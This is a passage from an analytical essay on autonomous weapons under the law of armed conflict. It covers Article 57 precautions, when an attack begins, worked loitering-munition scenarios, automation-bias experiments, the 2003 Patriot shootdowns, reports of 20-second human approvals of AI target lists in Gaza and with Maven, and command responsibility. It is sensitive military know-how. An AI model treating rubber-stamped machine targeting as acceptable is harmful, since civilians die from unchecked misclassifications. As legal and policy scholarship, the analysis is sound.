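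Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes through the article clause by clause and finds no requirement for human judgement. In Jensen's view, the article requires an analysis, which a machine may one day do as well as a person or better. Jensen argues that the legal standard should be the best possible application of the rules, whether by a human or a machine. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the US defence department's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Ney regarded human control as a useful means of protecting civilians.

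The drafting history is of limited help. Switzerland complained at the negotiations that the phrase "those who plan or decide" might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and Austria, the Netherlands, Sweden and Afghanistan raised similar concerns. Most delegations still preferred a single phrase that covered everyone, including a junior commander in close combat. The delegates were arguing about the rank of the people who would decide, so the debate does not show whether they meant to exclude machines or would have accepted them.

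Jensen also argues that no prohibition exists because states have reached no consensus that the law requires human involvement. This is a good argument against a new rule that some states want, but it is weaker as a reading of Article 57, because states can disagree about a duty they have already accepted.

Jensen and the ICRC agree that officers who order an autonomous weapon into battle are among those who plan or decide on an attack, so they keep the duties in Article 57. They disagree on whether an officer can fulfil those duties by relying on an analysis that the machine will make later, about a target the officer has never heard of.

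Jensen supports such reliance with an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to bomb an enemy position hidden by clouds. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, without gathering intelligence or carrying out a legal analysis. The example refutes the idea that the last person in the chain must judge the target. But before take-off, a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed that particular position. When an autonomous weapon finds its own target, nobody in the chain has examined that target. Ekelhof's example therefore better supports letting people share the judgement than letting them omit it.

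The duty to verify raises the same difficulty. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a commander with even slight doubt about a target should seek more information, and an attacker who cannot see the target should take greater care (cited in Bruun, Bo and Goussac 2023, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*). The user of an autonomous weapon can check in advance which kinds of object match the target profile and which of them are likely to be in the area, but cannot check the object that the weapon will eventually hit. The weapon's sensors arguably do this on the user's behalf, as binoculars do for a soldier, but a soldier looks and then decides, whereas the sensor reading triggers the strike without anyone seeing it. Article 57 does not settle whether that still counts as verification by those who plan or decide on an attack.

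States disagree about when the law requires a human judgement partly because they disagree about what the law regulates. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe three approaches. Some states and experts think the law is mainly about effects, so armed forces may divide the work between people and machines as they like if the results are lawful. The study cites Israel, Russia and the United States for versions of this view. Others, including Switzerland, think people must make the required decisions themselves. Papers from Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom illustrate a middle position, in which only people bear the legal duties but they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where this makes unlawful harm less likely. Boulanin and colleagues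 conclude that the law gives no general answer on how much human involvement it requires.

For SIPRI's later study, Bruun and colleagues gathered 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022. The experts broadly agreed that neither treaties nor customary law stops people from using autonomous functions to inform, support and even implement targeting decisions. They also agreed that this reliance has limits, but not on where the limits lie. Most or all of them accepted that engineers might program a form of doubt into a weapon to help apply the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. This would be an extra safeguard and would not replace a person's own assessment. A private workshop is modest evidence of what the law is, since its participants did not commit their governments to anything. But it does show that the dispute is about how much reliance is lawful, since hardly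 anyone there defended banning all reliance or allowing unlimited reliance.

### States outside the Protocol

The Protocol had 175 parties by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Besides the United States and Israel, non-parties include Iran and Pakistan, which signed but never ratified it, and India and Turkey, which have not signed it.

Customary law still binds these states. The ICRC lists the duties of precaution as Rules 15 to 21 of its study of customary law, and Jensen, who disagrees with the ICRC on many other points, accepts that Article 57(2) codifies custom that binds every state. Custom also covers more wars than the Protocol, which applies mainly to wars between states. The customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply in civil wars too, according to the ICRC's legal casebook.

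But the customary rules are worded differently. Bruun and colleagues point out that Rule 15 is in the passive voice, so it requires precautions without specifying who must take them. Other rules in the series address "each party to the conflict". An argument that depends on the words "those who plan or decide" is therefore weaker against the United States or Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, than against France, which is. The ICRC can reply that a party to a conflict acts only through people, but this does not establish how much of the work those people may leave to a machine.

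### When an attack begins

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition at 14:00. It reaches its search area at 14:20, detects an enemy radar at 15:05 and hits it at 15:06. Many of the rules apply to "attacks", so it matters when this one began. Article 49 defines an attack but does not specify when one begins or ends.

The ICRC's answer is 14:00, because people must make the legal assessments and cannot make them after activation. It treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack, but holds that all of them begin at 14:00. As an answer to Jensen, this reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that humans must make the assessments and infers the timing from that.

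The ICRC has a second argument, based on mines, which Boulanin and colleagues set out in more detail. The 1996 protocol on landmines repeats much of the Protocol I rule on indiscriminate attacks, but it replaces "indiscriminate attacks" with "indiscriminate use", which it defines as a kind of placement. If laying a mine corresponds to attacking, then so does activating a weapon that waits for its target. The comparison is reasonable, but the drafters may have written "use" because they did not think laying a mine was yet an attack, which would support the opposite conclusion.

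The study's other approach is to ask when somebody comes into direct danger. That could be 14:20, when the munition starts comparing whatever is in the area with its target profile, or 15:05, when it finds a match. The United States has argued that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only one part of an attack. Some of the experts in Stockholm held instead that every shot is an attack.

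If the attack begins at 14:00, the commander must judge every strike that could follow, including strikes on radars nobody has located yet. The commander must also allow for any relevant change a careful person could foresee. Because the attack is under way, the duty to cancel or suspend it applies for the full 66 minutes. If a reconnaissance drone finds an ambulance parked beside one of the radars at 14:40, the crew must recall or redirect the munition if it can.

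If the attack begins at 15:05, no person judges it when it begins. Three conclusions are possible.

- The weapon is unlawful, because nobody decided on this attack.
- The machine's own analysis is enough if it is good enough, which is close to Jensen's view.
- The commander's earlier judgement is enough, because Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it.

The last of these fits the words best, since planning always comes before the attack. But the commander must still assess at 14:00 what strikes might happen at 15:05, so choosing the later starting point mainly shortens the period in which the duty to cancel applies, from 66 minutes to one. Even that matters less than it seems, because Article 57(1) requires constant care for civilians throughout military operations, not only during attacks. A crew that saw the ambulance at 14:40 could hardly claim to be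 free to ignore it until the sensors found a match.

It is also unclear when an attack ends. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that it may end when the weapon switches off, runs out of munitions or stops searching. Sending the weapon a new target profile in flight may start a new attack, which would need a new legal assessment, but pausing and resuming the weapon may not start one. An army that wanted to make fewer assessments would have a reason to describe a long mission as one attack. The Protocol partly limits this by forbidding attackers to bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one.

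None of this establishes how long before an attack a person may make the judgement. The chair of the GGE summarised the 2020 discussions as requiring human control or judgement to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to the attack, and the group did not set a limit in hours in its 2026 report. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom think people can exercise judgement further in advance if the technology and the circumstances allow it.

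### Whether a technical feature is a precaution

Designers can build some safeguards into the weapon, such as having it switch itself off after a set time, hold fire when a reading is doubtful, or broadcast a warning. If these features count as precautions, better engineering could meet part of what Article 57 requires of people.

The ICRC says that such a feature does not by itself fulfil the duty. The precautions a commander must take depend on the particular attack, but the designer fixed the feature before anyone knew where the weapon would be used. The ICRC adds that advance instructions are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after the instructions are given.

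A factory timer that switches a munition off after six hours does not protect a ferry that crosses the search area in the first hour. But if the commander learns that the ferry leaves at 15:00 and sets the timer to switch the munition off at 14:50, the commander has taken a precaution and used the timer to carry it out. This suggests that a technical feature can be part of a precaution when a person has chosen or adjusted it for the particular attack.

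Some of the experts in Stockholm thought that the duty to cancel an attack obliges states to build weapons their users can stop. Others regarded fail-safes simply as characteristics that a commander should consider when choosing between weapons. On the second view, a weapon that nobody can recall is not unlawful in itself, but has few lawful uses. Germany has argued that a person need not always deactivate the weapon, because it may lawfully deactivate itself.

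Jensen is stricter than many supporters of autonomous weapons in one way. He writes that all such weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from their own sensors. No artillery shell could meet that requirement. Boulanin and colleagues report a related point from critics of mandatory supervision, who argue that a law requiring a human veto until impact would also outlaw ordinary "fire and forget" missiles. This is a strong objection to requiring constant supervision of every weapon, but it is less persuasive for a weapon that searches for a long time. A missile usually takes minutes to reach a target that someone has picked, while one version of the Harpy can stay in the air for up to nine hours.

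### A supervised weapon or a more accurate one

The ICRC thinks Article 57 may require attackers to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, so it does not accept the excuse that an autonomous weapon worked too fast for precautions or made it impossible to warn civilians. The same duty may require attackers to choose an autonomous weapon with a recall function over one without.

Wood and Heller draw the opposite conclusion from the duty to choose less harmful means, because the autonomous weapon may be more accurate. Jensen adds an argument from Article 57(3), which requires an attacker who can gain a similar advantage from several military objectives to choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Jensen thinks autonomous systems could help greatly with this choice because they can stay over an area for a long time and combine information from many sensors. Jensen therefore concludes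 that Article 57(3) strongly favours having them on the battlefield.

Jensen claims more than the argument supports, because Article 57(3) governs the choice of target, not of weapon. Software could compare the danger to civilians from attacking each possible target and present the result to an officer, who would pick the target. The army would gain all the benefit of the analysis without letting a machine start the attack.

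The duty to choose less harmful weapons, in Article 57(2), is a better basis for the claim. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly attacks one in every 100 civilian vehicles it examines. An older weapon wrongly selects three in 100, but needs an operator's approval before it fires. The operator has to stop more than two thirds of those mistakes for the older weapon to be safer. If the operator stops only half, the older weapon will hit 1.5 civilian vehicles in 100, and the duty favours the autonomous weapon, all else being equal.

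Often, though, the choice is whether to use the same weapon with or without an operator. If the operator stops even slightly more mistakes than they add, the weapon makes fewer mistakes with them than without them. The army would then need another reason to do without the operator, such as jamming or the speed of the threat, and that reason has to exist in the attack at hand. A commander could not rely on the general possibility of jamming if the radio link was working at the time.

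### What makes an earlier judgement go out of date

A commander's judgement remains valid as long as the facts behind it hold. A careful plan can allow for changes the commander foresees, such as the nightly closing of a bridge, but changes the plan did not cover require a fresh judgement.

A simple model shows how fast this need can grow. Suppose that such a change happens on average once every *H* hours, at random. The chance that at least one has happened after *t* hours is

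1 − e^(−*t*/*H*)

In a quiet place where *H* is ten hours, the chance is 3 per cent after 20 minutes and 45 per cent after six hours. In a busy place where *H* is two hours, it is 15 per cent after 20 minutes and 95 per cent after six hours. A larger search area also raises the chance, because more can change inside it. Nobody can measure *H* precisely, and many changes are harmless, but the model shows why the time limit and the choice of place must be considered together.

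The table applies this reasoning to seven conditions. All the proposals in the last column are the ICRC's.

| Condition | Less need for a fresh judgement | More need | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Military objectives by nature, such as warships | People, and objects that are targets only through use, purpose or location | Settled: the target must be lawful when the weapon strikes it. Disputed: whether this already rules out some types of target. Proposal: ban weapons that target people, and allow only military objectives by nature |
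| Civilian presence | None nearby | Civilians mixed with the enemy | Settled: distinction, proportionality and precautions apply. Proposal: use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Duration | Minutes | Many hours | Disputed: how old a judgement may be. Proposal: a limit on duration |
| Area | Small and observed | Large or unobserved | Widely accepted: users must limit the area. Disputed: how large it may be. Proposal: a binding limit |
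| Number of strikes | One | Many, especially one after another | Disputed: whether each strike is its own attack. Proposal: a limit on engagements |
| Predictability | The user knows what can trigger a strike and what it will do | The weapon's behaviour can change after activation | Settled: the user must be able to direct the weapon and limit its effects. Disputed: whether unpredictability is a separate ground for a ban. Proposal: such a ban |
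| Ability to intervene | Not needed if the judgement will clearly stay valid | Needed if important news may arrive during the mission | Settled: a duty to cancel or suspend when the problem becomes apparent. Disputed: whether users must always keep the means to do so. Proposal: supervision as far as feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

The ICRC presents its proposals as additions to existing law. It believes that a rigorous legal review should already lead a state to adopt many of the proposed limits, but accepts that existing law does not answer every question and that states disagree about what it requires. The distinction between proposed and existing law matters most for weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, but it does not claim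 that every such use is already illegal.

Military objectives by nature are the easiest case because their status hardly changes. Bruun and colleagues found that states were relatively comfortable with such targets but had not agreed that all others are off limits. One participant in Stockholm thought the important question was whether a designer can translate the target into technical indicators. That standard would allow autonomous attacks on some objects that are targets only because of how they are used, if that use had a reliable visible sign. A column of lorries towing howitzers might qualify, but lorries with closed canvas covers would not.

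The behaviour of swarms and of weapons that continue to learn is harder to predict. A commander may be able to give only probabilities for what a swarm will do, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to direct it or limit its effects. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature when machine learning controls them. States have not accepted a conclusion this broad. The Stockholm experts did agree that the law prohibits "predictably unpredictable" weapons. This covers a weapon known to behave erratically, but not necessarily one with a well-measured chance of error.

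Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, wants people to decide wherever the principles of humanity and military necessity conflict, but not necessarily in more automatic and instinctive behaviour, such as close-quarters combat. By the ICRC's criteria, however, close-quarters combat is among the worst settings for relying on an earlier assessment, because enemies may be wounded or surrender within seconds. A soldier who fires by reflex has little time to exercise judgement, but that does not show that a machine can recognise those changes.

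### What the commander has to judge

"Human judgement" covers several distinct questions. The experts in Stockholm listed six things that the user of an autonomous weapon should know.

1. Which kinds of people or objects the weapon could strike during its period and area of operation.
2. What influences whether and when it uses force.
3. Which features of the surroundings could affect how it works.
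4. How and when the user can interact with it.
5. The facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful.
6. The risk of errors, malfunctions and mistaken targets.

Several of them thought that the law could not reasonably expect a user to have deep knowledge of the programming. That seems right for most users, just as a pilot need not know how to design a bomb's guidance system. But the ICRC points out that a pilot must know whether the bomb is guided by satellite signals or a laser, because jamming defeats satellite guidance and smoke defeats laser guidance. The user of an autonomous weapon needs comparable knowledge, such as whether its camera still recognises the target after dark and how the weapon reacts to decoys.

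A test report can supply much of this information, but the commander's legal conclusion also depends on the attack's place, time and purpose.

### Twenty minutes against radars at sea

Suppose a commander wants to blind the air defences of a group of enemy warships before an air raid. The munition will search a ten-kilometre by ten-kilometre area of open sea. It responds only to two types of military air-defence radar, can strike once, and destroys itself after 20 minutes if it finds nothing.

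Most of the conditions are favourable. Warships and their radars are military objectives by nature, and because of the raid, destroying them offers a definite military advantage. Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" for civilians in operations at sea, and the main one here is to check for other ships. A merchant ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the crew needs a recent picture of the search area and a 12-kilometre belt around it, about 1,070 square kilometres in total. A patrol aircraft could provide that. If the munition searched for six hours, the belt would have to be 222 kilometres wide, and the crew would have to watch about 164,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Tunisia.

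With such a picture, the commander can judge every strike the munition might make. That judgement will be at most 20 minutes old and probably still valid at the moment of the strike, so the commander probably needs no fresh one then, whether the attack begins at activation or when the seeker finds a radar. Jensen's approach leads to the same result if a legal review has shown that the seeker reliably identifies the two radars.

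Some risk remains because a warship might surrender, or its crew might abandon ship, while its radar is still transmitting, and the seeker would detect neither. The single strike reduces this risk because the weapon cannot go on to attack a ship it has already disabled. Before launching a second munition, the commander should find out what the first one did. If the launching crew can recall the munition over a working link, it should keep the link open and act on any report of a surrender or an approaching ferry.

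The mission also nearly satisfies every limit the ICRC proposes. But if the commander left out a feasible recall link, the mission would fall short of the proposed rule on supervision, and perhaps of the existing duty to take precautions.

### Six hours against trucks near a town

In the second mission, a munition searches the roads around a town from 14:00 to 20:00 for trucks that supply enemy troops. The enemy uses both purpose-built army trucks and civilian ones it has taken over. The target profile is a truck's size, shape and engine heat, and the weapon may make up to four strikes.

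A truck the army has taken over is a military objective only while the army is using it. The same truck might carry ammunition at 14:30 and a family's furniture at 17:00. During a six-hour mission, a truck that is 360 kilometres away at launch could reach the town's roads by driving at 60 kilometres an hour. Over those six hours, schools close, people drive home from work, and it may get dark, which can change both the traffic and what the sensors detect.

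If the attack begins at activation, the commander has to judge at 14:00 whether every truck that could trigger a strike before 20:00 will be a lawful target. On a road that civilians use, a commander could not honestly conclude that every truck will be. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

If the attack begins when the sensors find a match, the weapon has to determine at that moment whether the army is using the truck, and nothing in its profile would show this. The mission therefore also fails Jensen's test, under which no state may use an autonomous weapon that cannot apply the rule of distinction. The two readings would lead to different conclusions only if a future weapon could reliably determine what each truck was being used for. Jensen would then see no legal obstacle, but the ICRC would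 still require a commander who could assess the possible strikes in advance, and would doubt that anyone could do so for six hours of traffic.

Proportionality is no easier to judge, because the military advantage and the risk to civilians vary from truck to truck. A truck may be carrying the only fuel for a tank battalion or nothing at all, and it may be alone on the road or beside a bus. The commander cannot add up the advantage of all four strikes unless they belong to a single concerted operation, and the weapon has no information about the military value of each truck's load.

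The commander could divide the six hours into 18 periods of 20 minutes, each with a new activation. This would keep the judgement more recent, but it would help only if someone obtained new information each time, and the target profile would still be crude. The commander could also limit the profile to armoured troop carriers. This would remove most of the uncertainty about what the weapon might hit, though not about who might be standing nearby, but the weapon would no longer attack the trucks that the commander wanted to stop.

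Alternatively, an operator could look at each truck through the munition's camera and decide whether to strike, but the weapon would then no longer be working autonomously. If a reliable link is available, Article 57 may well require the operator to do this, because the operator could see things that the target profile cannot verify, such as a truck unloading at an ammunition dump.

The army could also try to keep civilians off the road by announcing a closure, putting up barriers where it controls the approaches, and using a drone to check whether traffic had stopped. These precautions would make an autonomous attack much easier to justify. But a warning does not change anyone's legal status. A driver who has not heard of the closure, or who ignores it to reach a hospital, is still a civilian, and the commander would have to expect some drivers like that over six hours.

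## Whether commanders can supervise these weapons and answer for them

An operator who checks each target through a munition's camera makes an attack more lawful only by stopping strikes that the software got wrong. If the operator approves everything, the check only delays the attack. Similarly, a commander who sets limits in advance without knowing how the weapon fails may not prevent those failures. Experiments and several wars provide some evidence of how well people do both jobs.

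### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, acted on wrong advice. In each of ten rounds, the cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They ran the experiment in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger who did the same task in 2022.

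In the easier rounds, people could check the AI's advice against the picture. When that advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8 per cent of the time, and the public 18 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and skill at the task. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better result, but accept that they cannot prove it.

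A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the machine had no reason to switch, and the study did not count this as automation bias. So the 8 per cent figure does not mean that a cadet would catch the other 92 per cent of a weapon's mistakes. Even in practice rounds without a time limit, the cadets identified only 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, and the public 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. An operator's own skill at recognising targets may therefore matter as much as resistance to bad advice.

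Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure probably overstates people's distrust of AI. The comparison covers 2,108 rounds, which is close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many rounds in which the advice confirmed a person's first answer.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time versus 4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was human or artificial made almost no difference. The researchers regard this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the cadets were relying on the description, because the "tested" adviser was no more accurate in the experiment than the other one.

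The cadets were volunteers at a screen, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment also did not measure how often people miss a problem when the machine gives no warning. That matters more for someone supervising an autonomous weapon, who may have to notice a mistake unprompted.

Earlier research gives reasons for caution about better software. A 2022 survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge of AI, and that a little knowledge could make it worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose that a weapon picks the wrong target three times in 100 and its operator stops two of the three mistakes. An improved version errs only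 once in 100, but the operator has come to trust it and stops only one mistake in five. The rate of strikes on wrong targets falls only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, even though the software makes two-thirds fewer mistakes.

Experience does not reliably prevent automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss what the automation had not reported.

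### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three people.

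On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal puts it at less than a minute and adds that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, killing both people in the Tornado.

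The Tornado had not replied because its transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The symbol on the Patriot display also did not show how broadly the computer defined an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered many types from around the world instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq, and the descending jet met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air traffic. They also lacked one set of codes for querying friendly aircraft. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

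Commanders then wanted a second look before each launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who investigated the incidents, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

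In the Tornado case, people decided to fire, but they relied on a wrong classification that they had little means of checking. In the F/A-18 case, the added human step set off the launch, because the officer did not know or did not remember what the order would do. Both crews were formally in charge of the weapon. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

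Operational tests before the war had given the Army some warning that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but this information was never included in the crews' training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, found that the system's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles, so even a very low rate of false alarms could produce several wrongful strikes, as on the road where most of the trucks were civilian.

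The board still considered the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of those nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The two aircraft carried allied military personnel, whom the rule of distinction does not protect, so the case is evidence more about supervision than about IHL violations.

### Twenty seconds for a target

The best-known reports of hurried human checks concern Lavender, software the Israeli military used in Gaza to rate people by their likely links to militant groups. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, intelligence officers admit to spending about 20 seconds approving a strike, although they knew Lavender made mistakes. Fortune (2024) reports claims that Lavender's list at one point held as many as 37,000 people, that the system was 90 per cent accurate, and that officers mostly confirmed only that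 the target was a man.

These sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. The Conversation quotes the Israeli military's response that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the errors reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. So it is well established that some officers described such checks to journalists, but not that the checks were general practice.

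If the reports are right, technology did not make the checks short. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, which 40 officers could do in roughly a month. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue probably all contributed to the short checks.

American accounts are similar but less detailed. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that large language models raised the capacity of the Maven targeting system from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. The journalist Katrina Manson describes an artillery targeter who doubted the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little indication of why it had flagged each target. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told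 senators that humans make the decisions. But Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on AI's part in them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

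Slower human checks can fail too. The school in Minab was on a site that American analysts had listed in advance as a military target. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. But one leading model marked the same school in most of its responses in the Vals AI test, which gives reason to doubt that claim.

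All this evidence concerns decision-support software rather than autonomous weapons, whose commanders have no list of targets to approve. The reports show that a rule requiring human approval achieves little unless the army also provides time, information and enough staff. A supporter of autonomous weapons could argue that replacing a 20-second review with a well-tested machine would lose very little. That is a fair criticism of such a short review, but it is also a reason to give the officer ten minutes instead.

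### Speed and the power to intervene

A person can stop a strike only if there is time to notice the problem, understand it and act while the weapon can still be stopped. Against ballistic missiles there is often too little time. After the F/A-18 incident, Patriot units could fire only with the Air Force's specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because permission would often have arrived too late. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

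Hawley accepts that some attacks, such as a large salvo of missiles, require a high level of automation. But many targets of a loitering munition don't require it. A parked howitzer, for example, will probably still be there after a two-minute check, though a mobile radar may have switched off by then.

The number of weapons per operator also matters. Suppose one operator supervises 20 munitions, each finds a possible target every ten minutes, and a proper check takes 45 seconds. The operator would have 90 minutes of checking to do in every hour. If the munitions hold fire until someone approves, the army will lose some targets. If they fire unless someone objects, civilians may die while the operator is checking another target.

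Long periods without an alarm are also difficult. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley has found that people are very bad at staying alert for so long and then quickly working out what is happening. Training can help, but Hawley wants crews to practise on confusing cases, because routine drills do not prepare them for situations where they would need to overrule the machine.

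A commander therefore needs much of the relevant information before activating the weapon. The Patriot case shows how specific that information must be. Knowing that the system identified anti-radiation missiles was not much use. The commander needed to know that the criteria were broad enough to include a descending jet, that tests had already revealed misclassifications, and that a missing reply might mean a broken transponder. The commander also needed to know what an order to make the launchers ready would do in automatic mode. Similarly, the commander of a weapon that recognises trucks needs to know which civilian vehicles it confuses with military ones and what it does when its sensor is blocked or its link fails.

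### Intent, command responsibility and the state

If a strike kills civilians anyway, three separate bodies of law may determine who answers for it.

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the person must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted this as excluding recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The statute's main crimes in this area are intentionally directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack knowing that the incidental civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for similar crimes, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted it to include recklessness.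 National military law can also punish negligence.

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for other people's crimes. Under Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective command and control if three conditions hold:

- the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise proper control over those forces
- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit them
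- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a careless commander can be liable because the "should have known" standard is lower than the one in Article 30. But somebody else must have committed a crime. A weapon has no intent and cannot commit a crime, so on an ordinary reading it is not a subordinate under Article 28.

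A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that violates the Protocol to pay compensation if the case demands it. State responsibility still requires a violation, and a mistaken strike is not always one.

### A lorry with a faulty transmitter

Suppose the commander in the desert example keeps to the smaller mission, a one-hour search of five square kilometres for military radars. Testers have tried the seeker on 3,000 civilian transmitters without a false alarm, and a reconnaissance flight has found no civilians in the area. During the hour, a relief lorry arrives along an unmapped track. A rare fault makes its radio emit a signal like a military radar's, and the munition kills the driver and a nurse.

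The commander did not mean to attack civilians and had no reason to think it would happen, so he or she lacked intent and knowledge under Article 30. The same is true of the operator and the engineers who built the seeker years earlier. No subordinate committed a crime, so Article 28 does not apply to the general above them. The state may not have broken the law either if its forces took every feasible precaution. It could still pay the families voluntarily, as states sometimes do.

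Small changes to the facts lead to different results.

| What happened | War crime by an individual | Command responsibility under Article 28 | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have foreseen the fault, and everyone kept to the limits | Probably none | None, because no subordinate committed a crime | Perhaps none |
| A test report described the fault, but the commander never read it | Probably none at the ICC, though national law may punish negligence | None | Likely, for a failure to take precautions |
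| The operator deliberately set the weapon to attack relief lorries | Yes, by the operator | Yes, if the commander should have known and failed to act, and the crime resulted from poor control | Yes |
| The army ignored the first deaths, and the same fault killed again | Possible, if someone knew that the weapon would strike civilians | Only if a subordinate committed a crime | Likely |

The general's position is less clear over a whole campaign. The desert example assumed an average of 0.005 mistaken attacks per mission, so a general who orders 1,000 such missions can expect about five and can be more than 99 per cent sure of at least one. Anyone who orders a long bombing campaign also knows that some bombs will go astray, and lawyers do not usually treat that knowledge alone as an intention to attack civilians. One could still argue that the general is aware that civilians will die in the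 ordinary course of events. The expected mistakes matter more for the general's other duties, because they belong in the estimate of civilian harm and may make further precautions necessary.

### Defining control through command responsibility

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes using this body of law to define "meaningful human control" as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. The commander must be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations and explain them to subordinates, limit at least when and where it operates, and effectively investigate any unexpected action. Like meaningful human command, this definition does not require a person to approve each strike.

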